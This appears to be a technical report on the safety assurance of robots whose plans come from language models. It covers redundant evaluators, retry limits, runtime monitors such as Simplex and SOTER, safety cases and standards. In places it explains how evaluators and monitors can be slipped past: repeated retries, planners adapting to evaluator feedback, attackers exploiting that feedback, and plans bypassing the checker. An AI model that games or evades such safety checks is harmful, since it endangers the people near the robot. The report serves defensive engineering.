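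Suppressing false alarms can be dangerous too. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's system discarded its warning unless both main fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. One of these computers had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps, yet the system classified it as healthy. A robot designer would repeat this mistake by having the robot discard an evaluator's objection whenever the planner reports that its plan is fine.

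Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring the condition that matters for safety, such as the distribution of fuel between tanks, rather than checking whether a component meets its own specification. For the battery robot, that condition is whether an arm will touch live metal, which matters much more than whether the plan has the right format.

### Later refinements

Perfection is difficult to support with test results. A channel that has passed a million tests may be perfect, or it may have a fault that appears once in a billion tasks. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, point out that under the most pessimistic assumptions, even an infinite run of successes doesn't raise confidence in perfection. They replace it with "quasi-perfection", which only requires the channel's pfd to be below some tiny number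 ε. If q is the probability that B isn't quasi-perfect, then

> system pfd ≤ ε × (1 − q) + (pfd of A × q)

The designer can choose ε so that a quasi-perfect channel would probably never fail in the system's lifetime. A reactor protection system might face 100 emergencies in 50 years, so an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives a 99% chance of no failures. A robot that handles 50,000 battery packs in its lifetime would need an ε of about 1 in 5 million for the same chance.

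Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, apply the theorem to missed deadlines. Channel A has every function, and engineers measure its running time. Channel B has only the critical functions, and engineers calculate its longest possible running time from the code. Burns and Littlewood argue that because these two kinds of evidence are so different, an assessor's beliefs about the channels can be independent as well. This version of the theorem would suit an evaluator that has to finish its check while the robot is already moving.

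*Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* (Popov, 2021) examines how assessors update these estimates with test results. If they record only whether the whole system failed, the estimates can be too optimistic, even when there were no failures. Such records also lead to poor updates when the supposedly perfect channel fails while the other succeeds, because they count this as a success. A robot's log should therefore record each evaluator's verdict separately.

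Popov also found that the theorem's pessimistic assumption can lead to an overly optimistic conclusion. The theorem assumes that B, unless it is perfect, always fails when A does. A single test in which A fails and B succeeds would then prove that B is perfect. The assumption is safe for calculating an upper limit in advance, but assessors will get absurd results if they treat it as a fact when interpreting tests.

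### Could an evaluator earn a perfection claim?

A small rule-based evaluator is a reasonable candidate. To enforce the service-plug rule, it only has to remember whether the plug is in or out. If the robot has seven possible actions, there are 2 × 7 = 14 combinations of plug position and next action. If the evaluator handles all 14 correctly, it will judge plans of any length correctly under this rule. A person can check 14 cases by hand, and a proof program can check that the code matches them.

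Littlewood and Rushby consider a pnp between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a channel with strong evidence of this kind. But if final testing reveals even one critical failure, the channel is imperfect by definition, and they say engineers must replace it entirely.

The claim also does not cover errors in the scene description. Littlewood and Rushby treat whether a monitored condition matches reality as a question of reliability, because it can match on one task and not on the next. A mislabelled busbar, for example, belongs in C.

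Even a perfect evaluator misses hazards that no rule covers. Suppose four-fifths of the planner's faulty plans break the service-plug rule, and the rest involve hazards without a rule, such as laying the busbar across the module's terminals. With a pnp of 1%, the evaluator reduces the first group from 4% of tasks to at most 0.04%, but the second group stays at 1%. The total is at most 1.04%, nearly all of it from hazards without a rule.

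Such a claim isn't currently justified for an AI evaluator. Most of the evaluators described earlier have missed dangerous plans in tests, so their pnp is 1. The theorem then gives 5% × 1 = 5%, the same as having no evaluator. RuleGraph's clean record covers only 167 tests, and its language model contains billions of learned numbers, which can't be checked the way a list of 14 cases can.

An AI evaluator can still help with hazards that no rule covers, but the calculation must include its measured miss rate. If the evaluator misses 40% of these hazards in the example, their contribution falls from 1% to 0.4%, and the total falls from 1.04% to 0.44%.

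All these calculations assume one plan per task. If the planner can retry after a rejection, its pfd has to be the chance that at least one of its attempts is faulty.

### How much testing a claim needs

If a system fails on a share p of tasks, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so n trials without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Supporting a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. For 99% confidence, Littlewood and colleagues give 4,600 and 46,000 trials, and mention that Sizewell B's primary system was tested this way.

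A robot that dismantles 20 packs a day would need just over four years to complete 30,000 trials. If it fails once, establishing the same bound takes about 47,000 trials in total. If the developers then fix the fault, the cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as new and restart the count, since the repair may have introduced another fault.

According to *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, the trials count only if the software stays exactly the same, the conditions match the intended use, and the testers detect every failure. Small departures matter because software can behave very differently after a small change in its input. If a planner runs on a commercial language model, an update from the provider or an edit to the prompt could mean that earlier trials no longer count.

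Testing the planner and evaluator separately doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed. A few hundred tasks are enough to confirm the planner's 5% fault rate. To bring the combined rate down to 1 in 10,000, the evaluator must then miss no more than 1 in 500 of the planner's faulty plans, and confirming that takes 1,500 faulty plans without a miss. A planner that is faulty on 5% of tasks needs 30,000 tasks to produce that many. Testers could write faulty plans themselves, but the results could then understate how often the evaluator misses the planner's own faults. In the example at the start of this section, it missed 40% of those but only 10% of general faults.

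Some industries need far lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy of the system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

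Three redundant programs that each fail once in a million runs would almost never fail together if they were independent, but Butler and Finelli show that testing can't establish this independence. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would most likely see no joint failures. If they concluded that the programs were independent, they would calculate a system failure rate of 3 in 10 billion per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

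To support a claim of one dangerous plan in a billion tasks by testing alone, the battery robot would have to complete three billion tasks without a failure, which would take about 400,000 years at 20 tasks a day. The possibly-perfect channel replaces some of this testing with proof, but it can't bring the claim for the whole system below C.

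## Deciding what happens after a rejection or a disagreement

After the system rejects a plan, the robot still has a task to do and may already be partway through it. The system can repair the plan, rerun the planner, switch to a simpler planner, ask a person, or put the robot in a safe state, meaning one it can hold without causing harm. Some of these responses create another opportunity for a faulty plan to reach the robot.

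### Choosing a response

| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the plan | The evaluator has found one small, local fault | The repair breaks another part of the plan |
| Ask the planner again | The fault looks like a chance error, such as a garbled coordinate | Repeated attempts produce a faulty plan that the evaluator misses |
| Switch to a simpler planner | The task is routine and the simpler planner covers it | Both planners use the same wrong scene description |
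| Ask a person | The instruction is ambiguous, or the evaluators disagree about something a person can check | The person is overloaded or out of contact |
| Enter a safe state | Nothing else has worked, or time is short | Stopping is dangerous at that moment |

An automatic repair can be worse than the original fault, as with the filter that could delete a garbled service-plug step from the battery plan. *Planning to Stop* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes software that limits repairs when planning motions for robots that must stop inside a small goal area. If a motion fails only because the robot might stop slightly outside the area, the software calculates which shifts of the final manoeuvre would keep it inside. It tries at most three repairs, none longer than 35 cm, and repeats the whole check on each repaired motion, because a new ending also changes what the robot's body might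 hit. For a battery plan, the equivalent would be to insert "pull the service plug" before the first busbar action and then recheck every step.

A simpler planner might just store a procedure for each common pack model. It covers fewer packs than a language model does, but engineers can test every sequence in advance. The evaluator still has to check its plans, because a procedure written for a complete pack may be wrong for a partly dismantled one.

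The reason evaluators disagree often suggests how the system should respond. For example, if one evaluator treats a circuit as live and the other treats it as dead, a voltage probe can show which is right in seconds. If the system instead requests new plans until both evaluators approve one, it may never determine whether the circuit is live.

### Asking a person

Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask for help. A language model scores several possible next actions, and the system keeps those that score above a threshold. Its designers set the threshold using example instructions with known answers, so that the remaining actions include the right one with a chosen probability. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, the robot asks the user. The probability is reliable only if new instructions resemble the examples.

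People can also become a bottleneck. Suppose one supervisor looks after 20 robots, each robot sends one question an hour, and each answer takes two minutes. The supervisor is busy for 40 minutes of every hour. If a delivery of damaged packs triples the number of questions, two hours of work arrive every hour and the queue keeps growing.

Waiting for human confirmation delayed some of Waymo's driverless taxis in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask staff for confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

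Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the power cut knocked out mobile networks. One event can therefore make robots need human help and prevent them from reaching it, which is a common-cause failure like those that affect several evaluators at once. A robot that asks for help needs somewhere safe to wait and a rule for what to do if nobody answers.

### Why unlimited retries weaken a check

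Suppose that on a hard task the planner writes a faulty plan 60% of the time, and the evaluator accepts 10% of faulty plans and 90% of safe ones. On a single attempt, the system then releases a faulty plan 6% of the time (0.6 × 0.1) and a safe plan 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9). The evaluator rejects the plan the other 58% of the time.

If the system tries again after each rejection, up to N times, and the attempts are independent, then

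> P(faulty plan released) = (0.06 / 0.42) × (1 − 0.58ᴺ)

Here 0.42 is the chance that an attempt passes the check, and 0.58ᴺ is the chance that all N attempts fail it.

| Attempts allowed | Faulty plan released | Safe plan released | No plan released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 36.0% | 58.0% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 56.9% | 33.6% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 69.0% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 80.1% | 6.6% |
| Unlimited | 14.3% | 85.7% | 0% |

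*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the general form of this equation, and *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) uses a similar model. In every row, one released plan in seven is faulty. Retrying doesn't make a released plan more dangerous, but it makes the robot act on tasks where it would otherwise have stopped. If stopping is harmless, each extra attempt therefore leads to both more finished work and more accidents.

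Real attempts are rarely independent, because some tasks are harder than others. In Iyengar's example, a small language model solved the average maths problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Given the measured success rates, ten attempts would solve only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Retries can be much more dangerous when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the 60% fault rate is an average over two equally common kinds of task, and the planner's plans are faulty 20% of the time on one kind and every time on the other. The system still releases a faulty plan 6% of the time with one attempt, but 14.9% of the time with three attempts and 51% with unlimited attempts. The risk grows this much because any plan that passes the check on the second kind of task is faulty.

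*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checking the same plan again from asking for a new one. A majority vote over several checks of one plan helps mainly when the errors are random, but in Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one maths test were judged correct by at least six of eight AI judges.

The design therefore needs a retry limit. If the designer will tolerate a faulty plan on at most 10% of the hard tasks in the table, the limit is two attempts. The count should cover the whole task, so that restarting the planner or rewording the request doesn't reset it.

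### How feedback changes the odds

Retries work better when the planner gets feedback on what was wrong. In the block-stacking study that Samani and Atkeson discuss, 40 of GPT-4's 100 initial plans were valid. After GPT-4 revised its plans using feedback from a symbolic validator, 88 were valid. The validator never approved an invalid plan, so the extra attempts did not let through any plan that broke its rules.

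Detailed feedback from a fallible evaluator can help or hurt. Suppose that on the hard task, feedback halves the planner's fault rate on the second attempt, from 60% to 30%. If the evaluator still misses 10% of faulty plans, the chance of releasing a faulty plan within two attempts falls from 9.5% without feedback to 7.7% with it, and the chance of releasing a safe plan rises from 57% to 73%.

However, the planner may fix only the faults the evaluator noticed, leaving those the evaluator tends to miss. If the evaluator misses 40% of the faulty plans on the second attempt, the system releases a faulty plan 13.0% of the time. In that case, the system releases faulty plans more often than it would without feedback, even though the planner makes fewer of them. Deliberate attackers benefit in the same way, as the earlier tests of RoboGuard and SafePlan showed.

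As a precaution, a system can keep a second evaluator and withhold its reasons from the planner. If this evaluator rejects a plan that the first one approved, the system stops retrying and asks a person.

### Checking plans while the model is still reasoning

Many newer language models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *SafeInferCom*, published in October 2026, checks plans during this reasoning instead of waiting for the final answer. It works as follows:

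1. Software watches for words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. It pauses the model there, up to 20 times per task.
2. In a separate branch, the same model writes down the plan that its reasoning implies so far.
3. A formal checker tests the plan against a PDDL description, and the software discards the branch.
4. If the plan is valid, the system stops the model and uses that plan. If the plan breaks no rule but doesn't yet reach the goal, the model continues.
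5. If the plan breaks a rule, the system inserts an explanation into the model's reasoning. If the same violation appears at three checks in a row, it tells the model to reconsider its whole strategy.

Stopping at a valid plan matters because models sometimes find one and then replace it with an invalid one. On one set of elevator tasks, when the largest of three models gave a wrong final plan, it had already found a valid one 84% of the time. The models also often failed to detect their own mistakes, and revised fewer than 37% of their rule-breaking plans by the next check.

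The main test used 500 planning puzzles and three sizes of one model, measured in billions of learned numbers:

| Method | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Stop at the first valid plan, without feedback | 13.0% | 60.0% | 88.6% |
| Feedback only after a complete plan, up to three rounds | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
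| SafeInferCom in each of up to three rounds | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |

For the middle-sized model, ordinary feedback after a complete plan worked better than SafeInferCom alone. Combining them worked best for all three models. With the largest model, the combination averaged 116 seconds per task, compared with 132 for a single attempt. A classical planner solved all 500 puzzles, so language models would be a poor choice for these tasks. In a household simulator, which is closer to a robot's work, SafeInferCom raised the middle-sized model's success rate from 20% to 59%, and the combination raised it to 69%.

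These figures measure whether plans were valid, and most rule violations in the puzzles were physically impossible actions rather than hazards. The guarantee also depends on the checker. *SafeInferCom* mentions that learned evaluators could replace the formal checker, but each check would then be another chance to approve a faulty plan. Planning can include up to 20 pauses and a final check. If all 21 plans checked were faulty and the evaluator had an independent 10% chance of missing each one, it would approve at least one 89% of the time.

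### When stopping is dangerous

If the evaluator rejects a plan before the robot has started, doing nothing is usually safe, but it may not be partway through a task. Suppose arm A is holding a battery module above the bench when the evaluator rejects the rest of the plan. If the emergency stop cuts power to a gripper that needs power to hold on, the module falls. Under the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, a normal stop should not unintentionally release the load, according to IBF Solutions.

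Balancing robots are harder to stop than conventional machines, which become safe when they lose power. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain that a walking humanoid falls over without power, so its safe state is to stand still under active control. They built a work cell in which a light curtain and an emergency button send a stop command to a humanoid through certified equipment. However, the robot's own balancing software must carry out the stop, and it has no safety certification. A failure in that software may both cause the emergency and prevent the robot from stopping safely. In mid-2026, a safety standard for self-balancing industrial robots from ISO, the international standards body, was at the committee-draft stage.

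A humanoid can't stop safely from every position, even when its balancing software works. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, simulate emergency stops from many moments in a task and train a neural network to predict which will succeed. If the predicted chance of a safe stop drops below a threshold, the robot stops while it still can. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) reports a 96.4% success rate over 179,650 simulated starting positions. It also notes that in a fast run or a sharp turn, trying to stay upright can be worse than a controlled fall.

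Before the robot moves, a plan evaluator can check that the robot will still have a safe way to stop after each step. Before arm A lifts the module, for example, there must be a clear place to put it down.

### What can change between approval and execution

An approval applies to one plan in one situation, and either can change before the robot acts. A person can walk in, a pack can slide, or someone can push the service plug back in. Software can also alter the plan after the check, for instance by replacing an object's name with the wrong coordinates.

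Slow checks leave more time for such changes. The six-planner battery system took about 33 seconds to produce a plan, and someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers almost 50 metres in that time.

Zheng and colleagues use a digital fingerprint to tie each approval to a particular task and set of observations, and give it an expiry time. Planning, moving and stopping must all finish before then. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) recommends that the software executing commands also check each command's units, limits and coordinate frame, and the age of the observations behind it. Because conditions can change after a check, the voltage test described earlier should come just before the arm touches the busbar.

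### Handing over to a simple controller

The last layer of protection acts while the robot is moving. Goodloe, Scott and Perez (2024) describe runtime verification as software that detects a broken requirement during execution and steers the system to a safe state. For the service-plug rule, the monitor has to predict a violation and act before it happens, because by the time the rule is broken, the tool is already touching live metal.

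The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller with a simple, trusted one, and a monitor chooses between them. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the principle with a recovery block for sorting lists. If a fast but unproven program returns a wrong or late result, a slow but proven one sorts the list instead.

A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because nobody may know what the correct command is. Simplex therefore checks only whether the trusted controller could still keep the system stable after the command. If so, the complex controller may proceed. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose main flight software should keep the aircraft within limits that a simpler controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

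Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, apply Simplex to robots and give an exact rule for switching. The monitor runs at a fixed interval Δ:

The system hands control to the trusted controller if any possible command could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ. It hands control back once the robot is far enough inside that region that no command could take it out in that time.

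The safe region includes only states from which the trusted controller can keep the robot safe. The rule looks two intervals ahead because the monitor won't check again for one interval, and the trusted controller may need another interval to start.

Suppose an arm moves at up to 0.5 metres per second, needs 5 cm to brake, and has a monitor that runs every 0.1 seconds. The arm can travel 10 cm in two intervals and another 5 cm while braking, so the monitor must hand control to the trusted controller when the arm is within 15 cm of a live busbar. At 16 cm, the complex controller keeps control. The arm could be 11 cm away by the next check and 6 cm away when the trusted controller starts, which leaves enough room to stop 1 cm from the busbar.

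A real drone finished a short course in 10 seconds with the complex controller, which could cause collisions, in 24 seconds with the trusted one, and in 14 seconds with SOTER switching between them. In 104 hours of simulated flight, the trusted controller took over and prevented a likely failure 109 times. The drone also crashed 34 times, and in every crash the monitor had ordered the switch but the computer didn't run the trusted controller in time.

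Desai and colleagues had proved that the arrangement was safe, but the proof assumes that every program runs on schedule, and their computer's operating system didn't guarantee this. They expect a real-time operating system to prevent such crashes. The proof also assumes that the robot knows its position to within a known error. If the position sensor is faulty, the handover may never happen.

### When to hand control back

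A system can waste a capable controller by never handing control back to it. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, June 2026) found this with AMPLE-GNC, a simulated spacecraft control system. A small language model translates commands into a planning language, a verifier checks the results against constraints, and a learned controller steers the spacecraft. A runtime shield enforces nine temporal-logic rules on all three, and a proof program has checked the soundness of the shield's predictions.

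The learned controller can adapt to broken equipment during flight. It recovered from 97.8% of faults that reversed an actuator, a device such as a thruster that turns the spacecraft. But adapting takes time, and a shield that puts the spacecraft on hold and keeps it there can stop the controller from finishing. Shojaei gives the controller time to adapt by setting a recovery deadline, estimated from test data, and the shield intervenes if the controller misses it. With this change, the controller remained 94.5% autonomous and the shield still caught failures to recover.

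For some drone missions, no shield can guarantee that it will return control to the planner within a fixed number of steps. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) describes shields for these missions that work with the planner to recover as soon as possible.

After a serious event, a person should probably decide whether the robot resumes. In the self-driving system that Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023) describe in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, only a human safety driver can release the emergency brake. The battery robot could resume by itself after waiting for the other arm to move, but if there is an unexpected voltage on the busbar, it should stay stopped until someone has found the cause.

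## Arguing that the system is safe enough to use

Before a company puts the battery robot to work, it usually has to convince an assessor, such as a certification body or a regulator, that the robot is safe enough. It usually does this with a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context.

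### How a safety case is built

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems. A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A claim like "the robot is adequately safe" is too vague for any evidence to support directly, so the writer makes it more precise, then splits it into smaller claims until test results, proofs or records can support each one.

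Every split of a claim into smaller claims needs a "side claim", which explains why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. For example, a good planner and a good evaluator don't make a robot safe if its camera mislabels parts.

Bloomfield and colleagues also have the writer record "defeaters", or reasons for doubt. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log showing that the evaluator approved a faulty plan. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the support for the claim, for example that all the test plans came from a different planner. The writer answers each defeater with new evidence or a weaker claim. One way to find defeaters is to write a counter-case to try to refute the original.

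AI makes safety cases harder to maintain. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional cases assume a stable system with known ways of failing, but developers often discover what an AI model can do only after training it. An outside supplier may also update the model without the robot's owner having any say.

### A fragment for the battery cell

Suppose the top claim is that when the cell dismantles packs of one approved model, with the lid already off, an arm touches live metal on at most 1 job in 10,000. At 20 packs a day, this would allow one such contact about every 500 working days. (The numbers here are invented. A real limit would come from a risk assessment.)

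| Part | Claim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The rules overlook a way of touching live metal on at most 2 jobs in 100,000 | A hazard analysis, test plans with known verdicts, and two separately written sets of rules | Nobody thought of the hazard, such as a busbar that stays live after the plug comes out |
| Perception | A wrong label leads to contact on at most 3 jobs in 100,000 | The detector mislabels a live part on at most 1% of jobs, and a voltage probe misses at most 0.3% of those parts | Corrosion may both confuse the camera and stop the probe from making contact |
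| Planner | It writes a faulty plan on at most 5% of jobs | Trials on representative packs, with a fixed model and prompt | The supplier changes the model |
| Evaluator | It approves at most 1 in 1,000 of this planner's faulty plans | A proof of the rule logic, and 3,000 of the planner's own faulty plans without a miss | The testers used the evaluator's own rules to decide which plans were faulty |

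The planner and evaluator together contribute 5% × 1/1,000, or 5 jobs in 100,000. Adding the 2 from the specification and the 3 from perception gives 10 in 100,000, which matches the top claim.

Adding the probabilities doesn't assume that the failures are independent. As before, when two probabilities are multiplied, the second has to apply to cases where the first failure has occurred. The probe's 0.3% therefore has to hold for the parts that the camera mislabels, and a test on clean, shiny busbars wouldn't show that.

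The specification's figure of 2 in 100,000 is the weakest. Tests can measure how often the evaluator misses a known type of fault, but not how many hazards everyone has overlooked, so the figure is a judgement by people who know battery packs. An assessor could reasonably refuse to accept it.

### When the evaluator carries the claim

This fragment relies on both the planner and the evaluator. The company could instead assume that every plan might be faulty. The planner's 5% then drops out of the calculation, so the evaluator may miss only 1 faulty plan in 20,000, instead of 1 in 1,000, for the total to stay the same. If the planner gets three attempts per job, the limit becomes 1 in 60,000.

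In return, the company can change the planner without redoing the safety argument. If the argument relied on the planner alone, the company would have to run about 60,000 jobs without a faulty plan, and start again after each model update.

The evidence for the evaluator also has to change. Testing it on one planner's faulty plans is no longer enough, because the next planner may make mistakes that the evaluator misses. A proof that covers every possible plan avoids this problem, but as explained earlier, such a proof is realistic for a small rule-based evaluator and not yet for an AI one.

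The case also needs a new claim that no plan can reach the robot without the evaluator's approval and that the robot carries out exactly the approved plan. Engineers can gather evidence for this claim by trying to bypass the evaluator, for example by crashing it or altering a plan after it is approved.

### Integrity levels and redundancy

Engineers had methods for assessing redundant safety equipment long before language models. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety functions, and ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. Under both, the designer describes a safety function, such as "the arms stop when someone breaks the light curtain", and uses a risk assessment to decide how reliable it must be. IEC 61508 expresses this as a safety integrity level (SIL), and ISO 13849 as a performance level (PL):

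| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | – | PL a |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b and c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | – |

IEC 61508 also has a scale for rarely needed functions, based on the probability of failure on demand. ISO (2023) excludes such functions from ISO 13849-1. A plan evaluator runs every day, so the hourly scale applies.

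If the cell handles its 20 packs a day around the clock, the planner writes about one faulty plan a day. The evaluator in the fragment misses 1 in 1,000 of these, so it lets a dangerous plan through about once in 24,000 hours, or 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That rate is too high for SIL 1. For SIL 2, the evaluator would have to miss fewer than about 1 faulty plan in 40,000.

Redundancy is a normal way to reach the higher levels. In a Category 3 design under ISO 13849, no single fault may disable the safety function, which usually means building two channels. The standard also awards points for measures against common-cause failures, such as separating the wiring and using different technologies, and a redundant design needs at least 65 points out of 100.

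In IEC 61508, the beta factor, β, is the share of a channel's dangerous failures that affect both channels. Suppose each of two channels fails dangerously once in a million hours, and only a yearly test would reveal a failure. If the channels were independent, both would be out of action about 9 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. With a β of 2%, common causes add 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than twice as much. Adding a third channel exposed to the same causes would not reduce these common-cause failures.

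Beta factors describe random hardware failures, so they don't apply to two language models that have learned the same error. For software faults, IEC 61508 instead prescribes methods for specifying, writing and checking the program, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). Two sufficiently independent channels can together count as one level higher than either alone. But a commercial language model generally has no SIL, because its supplier didn't develop it using these methods. Adding a second language model therefore doesn't give the system a SIL, even if the two models are very different.

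### Standards for robots and AI

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial-robot standard, is the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025), and Part 2 covers integrating robots into a working installation. The battery cell needs both parts, since most of its hazards come from the packs and tools rather than the arms.

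BSI, the British standards body, notes that neither part covers the risks of robots that move around. ISO 25785-1, the draft standard for self-balancing robots, is meant to cover some of these risks. It will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't cover household humanoids. A second part, on integrating self-balancing robots, is planned.

The documents that deal directly with AI are less mature. ISO (2024) published the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 in January 2024. ISO distinguishes three uses of AI in it:

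- **AI inside a safety function.** An AI evaluator that carries the safety claim belongs here.
- **A conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment.** Examples are a light curtain or a rule-based evaluator around a language-model planner.
- **AI used to develop a safety function.** An example is a language model that drafts rules for an expert to approve.

TR 5469 describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to contain requirements in Part 1 and, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, guidance in Part 2. DIN, the German standards body, lists its version of Part 1 as a project that began in February 2025. TS 22440 is meant for use alongside existing functional-safety standards such as IEC 61508.

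### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories of product that need an outside assessment. Two involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure a safety function, and machines with such systems built in.

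The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek takes the term to cover behaviour that a system learned during training, as well as learning that continues in use. If this is right, an AI evaluator that the safety claim depends on needs an outside assessment even if its model never changes. A hand-written rule-based evaluator wouldn't count as self-evolving.

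The Regulation also sets new requirements for control systems. Intertek's *Understand the new Essential Health and Safety Requirements under the Machinery Regulation* mentions log retention, limits on machine-learning behaviour and protection against corruption.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. Most of the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add further AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

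Manufacturers have little detailed guidance for now. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the existing safety requirements apply in full, although the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards for AI yet. Manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act once those are officially recognised.

The Omnibus also changes the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. An evaluator clearly meets the first condition. A planner's purpose is automation, which doesn't count as a safety function, but the planner could still meet the second condition if nothing else stops its faulty plans. Basing the safety claim on a separate evaluator might therefore affect the planner's legal status as well as the engineering argument, though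 it isn't yet clear how authorities will apply the definition.

### What a certified stop can and can't prevent

Certified stops and speed limits respond to things that sensors can measure, such as a person crossing a light curtain or an arm moving too fast. They don't depend on why the robot is moving. In the battery cell, this makes them very good against some hazards and useless against others:

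| Hazard | Certified stop or speed limit | Plan check |
|---|---|---|
| A technician reaches into the cell | Stops the arms | Helps only if the scene description includes the technician |
| An arm swings too fast near a person | Limits the speed | Can't control the actual movement |
| A tool touches the busbar before the plug is out | No help, because the movement is slow and within the permitted area | Catches it with one rule |
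| An arm lays the busbar across the module's terminals | No help | Catches it if a rule or an AI evaluator covers short circuits |
| The robot puts a charged module into a shredder | Helps only if someone has blocked off the shredder | Catches it if a rule covers harmful outcomes |
| The detector labels a live busbar as a bracket | No help | No help if the evaluator uses the same label |

A conventional safety function can cover some of the hazards in the lower rows if it measures the relevant quantity. For example, a voltage interlock could disconnect the screwdriver's power until a probe reads zero, regardless of the plan or the label. But no simple sensor can detect whether a goal is harmful or whether two harmless steps are dangerous together, so those cases need a check on the plan.

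### Should AI carry a safety function?

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) states one view in its title. Automation World's *Why Industrial Operators Need Open Platform Ecosystems For AI-Driven Robotics* describes a common arrangement that already fits this view, in which AI interprets the task, a controller manages the motion, and a separate safety system governs when and how the robot may move.

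The main argument for this separation is that engineers can test a simple stop thoroughly, and planner updates don't affect it. Certified functions can also be quite sophisticated. Mantis Robotics (2026) says its unfenced robot arm, which slows down when it detects objects nearby, has 47 safety functions certified to PL d. National Law Review's *Implementing AI as a Safety Program Ally in Manufacturing Settings* explains that US law also doesn't let employers hand their safety duties to an algorithm, and that people must still oversee procedures for isolating energised equipment.

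In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that robots need checks on their plans as well as physical limits, because a collision filter can't recognise a misunderstood instruction and a plan check can't guarantee safe movement. They propose a "decision gate" that screens plans and an "action gate" that restricts the robot's movements as it carries them out. No plan or command would be able to bypass either gate.

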